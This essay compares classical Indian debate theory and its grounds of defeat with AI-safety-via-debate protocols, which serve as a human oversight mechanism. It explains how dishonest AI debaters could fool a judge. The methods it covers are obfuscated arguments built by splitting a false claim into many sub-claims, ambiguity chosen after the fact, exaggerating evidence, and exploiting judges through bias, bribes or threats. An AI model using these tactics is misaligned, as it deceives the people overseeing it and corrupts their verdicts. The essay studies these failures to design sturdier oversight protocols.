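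A reason is mistimed when part of it no longer holds at the relevant time. For example, a speaker might argue that striking a drum reveals a sound that was there all along, just as light falling on a pot reveals its colour. The colour is visible only while the light is on the pot. But a distant listener hears the drum after the stick has left it, so the contact cannot reveal the sound the way light reveals colour.

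Some Buddhists instead took this last fault to mean giving a reason too late, for example only after the opponent has asked "Why?" Vātsyāyana rejected their reading. He argued that a reason that supports a thesis still supports it even when given late or out of order, and that the list already has a separate ground for parts in the wrong order. He therefore recognised that an argument can be good even if its speaker could lose for presenting it badly.

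### Who is to blame when an argument fails to get across

Vātsyāyana justifies the rule against unintelligible speech (ground 8) by saying that people speak obscurely on purpose to hide a weak argument. His examples are double meanings, rare words and talking too fast. The speaker loses if neither the assembly nor the opponent understands after three attempts. The rule includes the assembly because otherwise an opponent could win by pretending to be confused.

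That check is weakest when the judge knows less than the debaters. Suppose an honest AI debater gives a correct but difficult proof, its opponent pretends not to understand it, and the judge really cannot understand it. As the rule is worded, the honest debater loses. Nyāya authors do not discuss this case, probably because they expected an assembly to include people competent to judge.

The rule would also miss a kind of sophistry that worries AI researchers. In an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning contains a false step that neither the opponent nor the judge can find with reasonable effort. Each sentence may be clear, but listeners who understand every claim still cannot tell which one is false, so ground 8 does not apply.

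The duty to restate (ground 14) puts the burden on the listener instead. If a speaker has stated an argument three times and the assembly has understood it, an opponent who cannot repeat it loses. Vātsyāyana asks what such an opponent could be objecting to. Udayana distinguishes this fault from grounds 15 and 17 by what the debater does next. A debater who admits that he doesn't understand loses on ground 15, one who leaves loses on ground 17, and one who keeps arguing anyway loses on ground 14. The duty to restate might have helped with the early GPT-4 debaters, which seldom answered their opponents.

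The two rules assign blame according to who has understood after three statements. The speaker is at fault if neither the assembly nor the opponent has understood, and the opponent is at fault if only the assembly has. If both have understood, the debate goes on. Neither rule covers the case in which only the opponent understands. That case is likely in AI debate, where two strong systems may follow each other easily while the judge does not understand them.

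The assembly has to do more under the rule on overlooking a fault (ground 19) than under the other two. A debater who misses his opponent's fault commits one himself, but he can't report it because he hasn't noticed the opponent's fault. Vātsyāyana points out that the opponent will hardly announce, "I had lost, and you failed to see it." So when someone asks who has been defeated, the assembly has to point out that the debater missed the fault.

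This makes it harder for two debaters to ignore each other's mistakes, whether from carelessness or by agreement. But the assembly has to find a fault that neither debater has mentioned, and AI debate is supposed to spare the judge that work. A judge who could reliably find such faults would have less need for an opponent to point them out.

### An exchange in six steps

Just before the list, Gautama describes a debate that goes wrong because both speakers return a charge instead of answering it. Prets sets out the steps using Vātsyāyana's example.

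1. The first speaker argues that sound is not eternal, because it comes from effort, like a pot.
2. The second replies that this is inconclusive, because effort can also reveal something that already existed.
3. The first answers that the objection is inconclusive too.
4. The second says that this answer has the same fault as the objection.
5. The first points out that the second has now admitted the fault in his own objection, by returning the charge without answering it.
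6. The second replies that the first did exactly the same in step 3.

Both charges of admission are correct, but the exchange establishes nothing about sound. Vātsyāyana finds fault with all six steps. In the first two, neither speaker gives a reason to decide whether sound is made or revealed. In the third and fourth, each speaker admits the other's charge (ground 18). The fifth and sixth only repeat what came before (ground 13).

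The first speaker could have prevented this at step 3. Vātsyāyana says he should have explained how to tell the two effects of effort apart. When effort reveals a thing, something must have been hiding it, as a lid hides what is in a jar. Nothing was hiding the sound before the drummer struck the drum, so his effort must have produced it. A rival could dispute this, but the dispute would at least be about sound. Vācaspati thought Gautama included the exchange to show students what to avoid.

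Prets blames the first speaker for failing to answer the objection in step 2, which he regards as a legitimate challenge. He finds support in a similar exchange in the Upāyahṛdaya, the early Buddhist manual. One speaker argues that the soul is eternal because, unlike a pot, it was not produced. The other says this leaves the matter in doubt. The first answers that one could raise such a doubt about any proof in metaphysics. His opponent replies that an example is supposed to remove doubt and this one does not, and that the first speaker has in effect conceded the objection. If the first speaker then goes back to his original argument, he is repeating himself, so the objector wins.

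The manual's ground 18 is a little harsh on a debater who replies "the same applies to you." If an objection would defeat every proof of a certain kind, including good ones, the objection may be flawed, and this reply can be a fair way to show it. The rule is safe only if it exempts a debater who goes on to explain why the shared standard is too strict.

Vātsyāyana could leave his exchange without a winner, but the judge in Irving and colleagues' game has to choose one. A judge who had to choose after step 6 could rely only on the speakers' manner and what he already believed about sound.

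### Fewer grounds in the search for truth

Gautama applied the whole list to debates fought to win. His commentators disagreed about how much of it applies in truth-seeking debate. The disagreement is over a phrase in his definition of such debate, which says that it must not contradict accepted doctrine. Vātsyāyana allowed three grounds: bogus reasons, missing parts and surplus parts. He derived the first from this phrase, but only for reasons of the contradictory kind, and the other two from the requirement that an argument have five members. Uddyotakara thought the phrase referred to ground 21, contradicting one's own doctrine. Jayanta considered this reading unsuitable and sided with Vātsyāyana, according to *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*.

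Udayana later sorted all twenty-two. Jha's notes give his totals:

- Six cannot arise in a truth-seeking debate.
- Seven can arise, but the other speaker should not raise them.
- Seven are open to the other speaker to raise.
- Two end the discussion once someone raises them.

So twenty of the twenty-two grounds of defeat would never end a truth-seeking debate. Udayana treated pointing out a fault and declaring a winner as separate acts. Jayanta similarly held that speakers must correct each other's slips and then carry on. Separating the two acts would also be useful in AI debate, because a judge can benefit from hearing about a fault without having to decide the debate on it.

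Todeschini offered a more general account of the list in 2010, which Keating summarises. Todeschini drew a comparison with the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that conversation depends on cooperation. Speakers expect each other, for example, to give as much information as the purpose requires and to avoid needless obscurity. Todeschini read the grounds of defeat as failures to make the contribution that a debate requires. Leaving out the example gives too little information, and hiding behind rare words is obscure. Some grounds also show what people expected of debaters. The rule about restating makes sense only if debaters normally restated each other's arguments, and the rule about overlooking faults only if they had a duty to object. Keating's point about rivals who must cooperate to fight also draws on Todeschini's paper.

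This reading explains why the same list includes faults as different as omitting an example and pretending to have an appointment. It explains less well why a debater in a victory-seeking debate may deliberately commit a fault and benefit if nobody notices. Grice's speakers rely on each other to follow the norms, but a Nyāya debater trying to win has to watch his opponent for violations. AI debaters trained to win would have to do the same.

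### Dharmakīrti's two grounds

Dharmakīrti had moral objections to the whole practice of debating to win, and he also thought the Nyāya list of grounds of defeat was badly made. He opens the Vādanyāya with a verse in which he accepts only two grounds. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's interpretation of nigrahasthāna (2)*, calls this a "totally new viewpoint" because it gives one ground to each side. The proponent is defeated for failing to state what proves the thesis, and the opponent for failing to point out a real fault.

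Both phrases are ambiguous in Sanskrit. The first can also mean stating something that is no part of a proof, and the second can also mean pointing out something that is not a fault. Dharmakīrti used this ambiguity to give the first five interpretations and the second two. Much of the old list fits under these interpretations. A speaker who digresses into grammar or leaves out the example has either failed to state what proves his thesis or stated something that doesn't prove it. Grounds 19 and 20, overlooking a fault and alleging one that isn't there, are the two meanings of the second phrase, which applies to the opponent.

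Dharmakīrti's main complaint, as Shah explains it, is redundancy. Logicians who already have a theory of bogus reasons, theses and examples do not need a second theory of how to lose, because a debater loses if someone shows that his reason is bogus. Suppose a man argues that sound is not eternal because it is perceptible. When told that universals are perceptible but eternal, he answers, "Who says that sound is not eternal?" Dharmakīrti says the counterexample has already beaten him, so disowning the thesis adds nothing. Vācaspati replied that the man disowns his thesis to avoid that defeat. He expects the charge of an inconclusive reason and retreats before his opponent can establish it, so he has not yet lost on that ground.

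Dharmakīrti is right about the logic, since the argument was bad before the speaker said anything more. But Vācaspati has a point about procedure. Listeners who remember the speaker's thesis can see that he has disowned it, even if they don't understand universals well enough to see that his reason was inconclusive. A ground of defeat that adds nothing for a logician may still help an assembly less learned than the speakers, although neither philosopher argues in these terms.

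Jayanta defended the list differently, arguing that Dharmakīrti's two grounds, properly interpreted, only repeat the two halves of Gautama's definition, misunderstanding and failing to understand. He took the twenty-two grounds to be illustrations of these, not a complete list. This answers the charge of redundancy, since examples may overlap. But it also gives up part of the advantage of a fixed list, because an assembly can then recognize new grounds of defeat that a debater cannot be sure of in advance.

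Shah thinks Dharmakīrti was largely right. He classes grounds 1 and 3 as plain cases of a bogus reason, and says much the same of ground 21. He says that falling silent, overlooking a fault and making a false accusation are each "hardly a logical point", and that the rule about evasion has no logical point at all. With some exceptions, he says, the grounds could arise only in a spoken debate, not a written one. He concludes from the attention Nyāya authors gave to such "humdrum problems" that the science of logic was still in its infancy.

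This is a fair judgement of the list as logic, but two of his examples, overlooking a fault and alleging a false one, don't support Dharmakīrti, who kept both as the opponent's ground of defeat. Dharmakīrti evidently thought that a theory of debate needs rules about what the speakers do, as well as a theory of good arguments.

Shah's remark about writing applies only partly to AI debate, which is usually written but still proceeds in turns. A transcript records what each debater said, so nobody has to rely on memory to show that a thesis has changed. But it doesn't show whether the opponent or judge understood, and a debater can evade a question in writing as easily as in speech.

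### Defeated but not wrong

Vātsyāyana introduces the list by saying that the grounds of defeat can apply to a person who defends a true doctrine as well as to one who defends a false doctrine. This limits what any verdict can prove. There may be a fire on the hill even if the speaker forgets to mention the kitchen as an example. A speaker may be right that sound does not last and still give a useless reason, or have no answer when someone brings up universals.

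How much a defeat reveals about the answer depends on which side tends to commit the fault. Suppose one of two debaters is right, and the debate ends as soon as either commits a particular fault. If the debater who is right commits it first in 10% of debates and the one who is wrong does so in 30%, then the loser is wrong in three out of four such defeats, and a judge could reasonably give them some weight. If both commit it first equally often, the defeat is no evidence of who is right. Self-contradiction is probably more common among people defending something false, since they have more to reconcile, while falling silent may depend mostly on quickness. Neither the Nyāya writers nor Dharmakīrti estimated these rates, but researchers could measure them in AI debates about questions whose answers they already know.

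Obeying every rule does not make the winner right either. Keating describes an objection that Siegel and Biro raised in 2008 to a modern theory of argument, which treats a discussion as successful if it settles a difference of opinion by reasonable rules that both parties accept. Siegel and Biro imagine a group of white racists who follow all the rules and agree that one of them should not vote for a black candidate. Their conclusion is still unjustified, because it rests on racist beliefs that nobody in the group questions. Keating thinks Nyāya has an advantage here because its truth-seeking debate aims at knowledge and not merely at agreement. But that aim alone would not correct the group's error if all its members started from the same false belief and nobody present could challenge it.

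Dharmakīrti's rules tie victory more closely to truth, but only for the proponent. A proponent can win only with a correct proof, and a falsehood has no correct proof, so if the assembly judges properly, it can believe what a winning proponent says. An opponent's victory shows only that the proof fails, and the thesis may still be true. A debater who commits one of the two grounds of defeat does not automatically lose. Sasaki argues from the rest of the text that the other side must also have earned its victory.

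Under the Nyāya list, by contrast, a debater can win because his opponent was slow, repeated himself or left early, and none of this supports the winner's thesis. To learn from such a debate, an overseer would have to record why a side lost as well as which side lost. If an AI debater lost because its reason was bogus, the overseer should reject the reason and look for a better one before judging the answer. If it lost because it broke off the debate or could not restate a point, it may be sensible to hold the debate again.

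## AI debate protocols with grounds of defeat built in

Theorists of AI debate also set exact conditions for losing, and they state them mathematically so they can prove how often a debater with a false answer will lose. The proofs depend on how much the debaters can compute and how reliable the judge is. Researchers have changed the rules several times after finding that an earlier proof relied on assumptions that were too strong.

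### What perfect debaters could show a weak judge

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a weak judge can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. The theorem covers counting primes as well as predicting where a deterministic physical process will end up after an enormous number of steps.

Suppose Alice claims that a simulation reaches a certain state after 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps, and Bob disagrees. They halve the disputed stretch each round, as with the primes, so after 40 rounds the judge has only one step to work out. Alice loses if she got that step wrong, and otherwise Bob does.

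Questions about games work similarly. To debate whether the first player can win from a given Go position, the debaters play from there, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the mistake. A real system might have to run half a trillion steps to find out, and no computer could do the work for harder questions in PSPACE.

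### One false claim among a thousand

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions. The researchers chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers wrote new rules to stop them. The table pairs each with the closest Nyāya ground of defeat, a comparison Barnes and Christiano do not make.

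| What the dishonest debater did | New rule | Closest Nyāya ground |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Each side states a set of claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them | Irrelevance (6) or evasion (17) |
| Used an ambiguous phrase and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement | Shifting the thesis (2) |
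| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of the debater's score | Repetition (13) |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer | Bogus reason (22) |

The saved copy of the debater has no access to the rest of the debate, so it cannot pick a meaning to suit later arguments. Nobody can copy a human debater, so in the experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

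None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about whether a number several hundred digits long is prime. It is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take far more computation than either debater has. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. Bob knows that one claim is false, but not which one. If he has to choose a claim to dispute, he will pick a true one 999 times out of 1,000. If he picks the false one, Alice can divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and he has to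 guess again.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so Bob's failure to find one means little. But they had no such reply to the arguments in the physics debates, and they say they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

They also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim *F*. The dishonest debater finds another claim, *A*, that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the "if" statement is false. If *A* is false, the "if" statement is true, since logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. The debater can split each of the two claims in the same way, giving four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting,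 there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

An honest opponent can only reply that the dishonest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long honest argument. The judge has trouble telling the two cases apart because every step in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

This means the 2018 theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for debaters with limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify in full. Much expert knowledge doesn't meet that standard. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a claim even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano add that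 a judge can trust an argument if random checking would find a flaw whenever the argument was wrong, either because the argument is short or because only a large number of errors could overturn it.

### Stopping at the disputed step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In it, the whole argument is written out, so an honest debater can always point to the false step.

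1. Alice writes out every step of her argument, in enough detail for a person to check any one of them.
2. Bob reads it and stops the debate at a step he believes is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.
4. Alice loses if the step is wrong, and Bob loses if it is right. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's conclusion stands.

Bob therefore faces both penalties that Nyāya imposes on a critic, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not make the comparison. He loses for a false accusation if he stops at a sound step, and for overlooking a fault if he lets a false step pass and Alice's wrong conclusion stands.

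Their main example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice's instructions tell her to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves one out and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it has such a flaw. Bob stops the debate there, and human raters judge whether it does. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. So Alice can lose even when most raters agree with her, if she misjudged how many would.

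The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument. If everyone always gave the same answer, the judge would need to ask only once. When people disagree, the number can be very large, and it depends on how much the conclusion can shift when their answers shift slightly. If the conclusion can shift by no more than the answers do, the constants in the published proof allow Alice an error of only 1/600 and require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a developer could accept a weaker guarantee.

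A more basic limit is that Alice has to write everything out. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system's own calculation may be quite short even when the version a person could check is too long to produce.

### Putting a probability on every sub-claim

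*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking large claims into smaller ones but no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each sub-claim, and Alice, the prover, has to find where his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
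2. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure, Alice on average gains the difference when she predicted its direction correctly, and loses the same amount when she predicted the wrong direction.
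5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Bob loses if he gives probabilities that conflict with each other, or with the human judgement, in a way that Alice can detect. Alice loses if she accuses him of an error in the wrong direction.

In Alice's example of 1,000 ranges, the protocol removes the gain from obfuscation. Bob says that the large number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These figures are consistent because exactly one range must contain a factor. If Alice picks a range at random and says that Bob's 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Saying that it is too high does no better. She could expect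 to gain only if she knew where the factor was.

An honest Alice has a different problem. Suppose her argument depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. Bob can say that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, but his claim makes her conclusion look certainly false. Alice can point out each small error, but she gets very little reward for it.

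Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a minimum reward only to an honest prover whose argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever the probability of error in each sub-claim is at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number. An honest prover who has only unstable arguments may lose. They accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from dishonest ones, and rejecting both is safer. They expect stable arguments to be common where many pieces of uncertain evidence support the same conclusion, as in empirical science, and less common in mathematics, where one wrong line can invalidate a proof. They suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims to a computer proof checker.

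The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the strategy Bob needs depends on the one Alice uses. In the proof, the bound on Bob's computing grows at least eightfold with every extra sub-claim, so ten sub-claims multiply it by more than a billion. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the 2026 version includes them as authors.

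Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In an earlier paper, she and Christiano had asked how to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. A protocol that rejects every fragile argument protects the judge but does not answer that question.

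*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes training language models with a version of this protocol on reading-comprehension questions. Guan and Hou report that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or carried no useful information, and they argue that scale alone does not explain this. But they started from models with only one billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match labels from stronger AI models instead of using the zero-sum reward. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the protocol, though it shows that a proof about ideal players doesn't guarantee that training will produce them.

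### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turned stability into an explicit ground of defeat. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote. They also agree on the number of levels, *d*, and the highest sensitivity allowed, *ρ*.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into sub-claims and answers each one.
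3. If her answers do not add up to her claim under the agreed rule, she loses immediately.
4. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above *ρ*, she loses immediately.
5. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
6. At the lowest level, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

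Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false. He only has to understand how the argument fits together.

In their example, an AI system has written a social-science paper and must show that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The debaters agree to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so 50 make a majority, and Alice says 66 of them support her. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single false claim could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

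Li and colleagues measure sensitivity as fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least one. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. When Alice claims 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so a weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion is false and Bob draws a paper with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of finding a lie is at least one divided by the sensitivity.

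The table applies the same calculation to other claims Alice might make about the 99 papers.

| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest that must be false if she has no majority | Bob's chance of catching a lie in one draw | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a limit of 4, Alice must claim at least 66 papers, or she loses before anyone opens any of them.

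This creates a problem when the true count falls just short of what Alice needs. Suppose exactly 50 papers support the assumption. If Alice says so, she loses at once, even though everything she has said is true. If she claims 66, Bob has only a 24% chance of drawing a paper that exposes her, so in a single debate she does better by exaggerating. Repeating the debate mostly fixes this. If one loss is enough to reject her argument, ten debates would expose the exaggeration about 94% of the time. Li and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it matters to a developer who plans to reward Alice for each debate separately.

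### How many debates it takes

Each level of the debate can reduce Bob's chance of following a lie downwards by a factor of up to *ρ*, so over *d* levels his chance of catching a wrong answer is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. The debaters need to repeat the debate roughly *ρ*ᵈ times, or a few times that number for greater confidence. If each claim has *q* sub-claims, checking the whole tree would mean looking at *q*ᵈ claims at the bottom. With 99 sub-claims per claim, a sensitivity *ρ* of 4 and three levels, *ρ*ᵈ is 64, while the tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. About 190 debates would catch a wrong answer 95% of the time, and the judge would answer at most one small question in each.

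The saving disappears if every step has to be true. Sensitivity then equals the number of steps, so a proof that needs all of its 99 lines has a sensitivity of 99. Alice could get under the limit by arranging a long proof in nested pairs, since a claim that depends on two others has a sensitivity of only 2. But with ten levels of pairs, the proof has 1,024 steps at the bottom, and Bob's guaranteed chance of finding a single false one is 1/1,024. The overseer would need about as many debates as steps. The sensitivity limit and the number of levels show in advance how much checking an argument could need, but the protocol doesn't make obfuscated arguments easy to check.

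Li and colleagues also prove a stronger result about incentives than the one for prover-estimator debate. In their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by playing honestly whatever the other does. The result for Alice assumes that she has an argument within the sensitivity limit and can answer all its sub-claims, and the result for Bob assumes enough repetitions. The result holds for every individual question, so a dishonest Alice cannot do well by lying only on a few unusual ones. Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to be easier to reach through training, because Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice.

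They also show that better rules could not reduce the number of checks by much. If every level of the argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, then any method that is right with probability 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*ᵈ human judgements, counting both those Bob predicts for himself and those the judge makes. In the three-level example, being right 95% of the time would take at least 58 judgements. With fewer, there would always be some set of answers that could reverse the conclusion but that Bob and the judge would probably not look at.

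This lower bound treats human judgement as a black box, so the debaters can learn about it only by asking questions and seeing the answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols with a single prover and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, one version requires an argument that still holds when a small share of the human answers are wrong, so it also excludes fragile arguments. Another version assumes that the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, which would avoid the black-box restriction. Li and colleagues think it implausible that similar methods could work for human judgement, because they would more or less require reading the code behind it.

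### What the judge has to get right

The most important assumption in Li and colleagues' proofs is that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. Even rare mistakes matter, because a liar may lose only one debate in 64. Suppose the judge gets 2% of the smallest questions wrong, at random. An honest Alice would then lose 2% of her debates, and a dishonest one might lose only 3.5%. Over 190 debates, the honest Alice would have about a 98% chance of losing at least once, so an overseer could no longer treat a single loss as proof of a lie. The overseer would have to compare how often each kind of debater loses, which takes many more debates.

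Systematic mistakes would do more harm, because Alice could steer her arguments toward questions the judge tends to get wrong, and human judges do make such mistakes. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed a judge who answers some questions wrongly as an open problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

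The debaters and judge must also agree on a rule for combining answers, and a person must be able to see that it applies. In the example, someone has to decide beforehand that a majority of published papers is good enough evidence. If most papers in a field share the same mistake, the protocol can work as designed and still confirm a false assumption.

### A fault missing from the Nyāya list

Like several of the Nyāya grounds, the rule against fragile arguments penalises an argument for its form. A Nyāya debater loses for leaving out a member of the proof or giving the members in the wrong order, even if the thesis is true. Alice likewise loses for relying on 50 papers out of 99, even if all 50 support her. But none of the twenty-two grounds covers a complete, clear and relevant argument that one small error would overturn.

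Under the Nyāya ground of defeat for surplus parts, debaters who have agreed to be brief can lose for giving a second example. Li and colleagues' rule instead requires Alice to have surplus evidence, because the 16 papers beyond a bare majority make her argument sturdy. The Nyāya rule saves the assembly's time, but it also removes support that would protect the conclusion if one reason turned out to be wrong.

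Nyāya authors may not have needed a rule against fragility because they expected the opponent to find the error. "Wherever there is smoke there is fire" is extremely fragile by Li and colleagues' measure, since one smoky place without fire would refute it. That did not matter much when an opponent could name the exception. Obfuscated arguments are dangerous because the opponent knows there is an exception but cannot find it.

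Dharmakīrti would probably have objected to the new rule. He held that a proponent is defeated for failing to state what proves the thesis, and an honest Alice with 50 genuine papers has stated it. Li and colleagues would reply that the judge cannot tell her from a liar who has 49 genuine papers. If Alice loses because her argument is fragile, the loss is therefore no evidence that her answer is wrong, and the overseer should ask her for a sturdier argument before accepting the opposite answer.

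## The case for improving the judge rather than the rules

Every AI debate protocol relies on a judge at some point, and a debater who can predict the judge's mistakes may win by exploiting them. AI researchers call this judge hacking. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* pointed out in 2019 that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or use bribes and threats. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it. If such weaknesses decide most debates, an overseer should spend less effort on rules for debaters and more on choosing, training and combining judges.

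### Tactics for an ignorant audience

The Caraka-saṃhitā tells physicians to consider who is listening before they argue. In the passage Sasaki translates, assemblies are either learned or ignorant, and each kind can be friendly, neutral or prejudiced. The text advises physicians not to debate anyone before a prejudiced assembly, even a learned one. It recommends long, jumbled sentences and ridicule before an ignorant assembly that is friendly or neutral.

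The physician should also announce that his opponent has abandoned his thesis, and the passage does not require this to be true. The reason given is that once people have heard that a man is defeated, they will go on saying so. Abandoning a thesis later became a ground of defeat in Nyāya. When listeners cannot check the charge, a debater can misuse a rule against sophistry by falsely accusing his opponent of breaking it.

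In effect, the physician is adapting to a weak judge. The text also mentions that some people would treat a superior opponent the same way, but that the wise advise against it.

Sudo's *Qualities of a Good Debater in the Ancient Indian Argumentation Theory* translates a scene in which Jayanta describes a respected teacher sitting among his pupils in a hermitage. A conceited stranger arrives, laughs at logic as a science for simple minds and denies that the Vedas have anything to do with liberation. The teacher cannot remember the proper proof. If he ignores the man, his pupils will decide that he has lost, and others who hear about it will stop following him. Jayanta concludes that the teacher should defeat the stranger, with tricks if necessary. The teacher needs tricks only because his pupils would take silence for defeat. If they didn't, he could admit that he had forgotten the proof and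 look it up.

### Who was fit to judge

Nyāya authors gradually turned the audience into a panel of judges. According to Sudo, the word for assembly in the Nyāya-sūtra may mean only "audience". Vātsyāyana had the assembly announce faults that a debater had missed. Uddyotakara preferred a word that literally means "inquirer", which he may have taken from Buddhist writers. He thought hostile debates needed judges but conversations between teacher and pupil did not. Later authors explained that people who want the truth already have the qualities of a judge.

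Jain works list four parties to a debate: the proponent, the opponent, the judges and a president. Bhāsarvajña gave the same list, and Sudo believes he was the first Nyāya author to do so. In Udayana's account, the judges settled the procedure and speaking order, assessed each side's merits and faults, told the loser he had lost, and explained the result to the public. The president, who might be a king, then honoured or disgraced the debaters. Varadarāja, a twelfth-century Nyāya author, also mentioned a clerk.

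| Author | Tradition | What judges should be like | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarāja | Nyāya | Acceptable to both sides, familiar with both doctrines, free from passion and hatred, and able to understand, remember and explain what others say | An odd number, at least three |
| Vādidevasūri | Jain | Acceptable to both sides, familiar with both doctrines, learned, bright, patient and impartial, with a good memory | Not specified |
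| Madhva (1238–1317) | Vedānta | Free from passion and hatred, expert in all the sciences and devoted to the god Viṣṇu | An odd number, or one judge without any faults |

Varadarāja wanted both the judges and the debaters to approve the president. Sudo notes that later authors wrote much more about the qualities of judges than about those of debaters. He thinks this is because the validity of an inference was enough to show whether a debater was good, while a hostile debate required excellent judges.

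AI debate is meant for cases in which judges know less about the subject than the debaters do, so an overseer cannot require them to know as much. Varadarāja's requirement that judges be able to explain what others have said is more practical. An overseer could ask judges to restate both arguments before ruling and discard the verdicts of those who can't.

Madhva's last requirement, that judges be devoted to Viṣṇu, shows how a panel can share a bias. Indian philosophers often debated religious questions, such as whether God exists. Judges chosen for this devotion would probably agree on the answer before anyone spoke, and adding more of them would not correct the bias.

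### Four ways to sway a judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone can change a verdict. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. Each side described the scene, argued its case and rebutted the other. The debaters could interpret the story's evidence but not invent any.

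Four of the debates, one for each story, had no manipulation. In the other 64, one side used one of four styles in its argument and rebuttal:

- **Anchoring:** it placed information early so that it would colour what came afterwards.
- **Verbosity:** it spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason.
- **Jargon:** it used technical or legal-sounding language that added nothing.
- **Fallacies:** it used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's view.

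Verbosity and jargon are fairly similar to the long, scripture-filled sentences in the Caraka-saṃhitā, although Liu and colleagues took their styles from modern research on bias.

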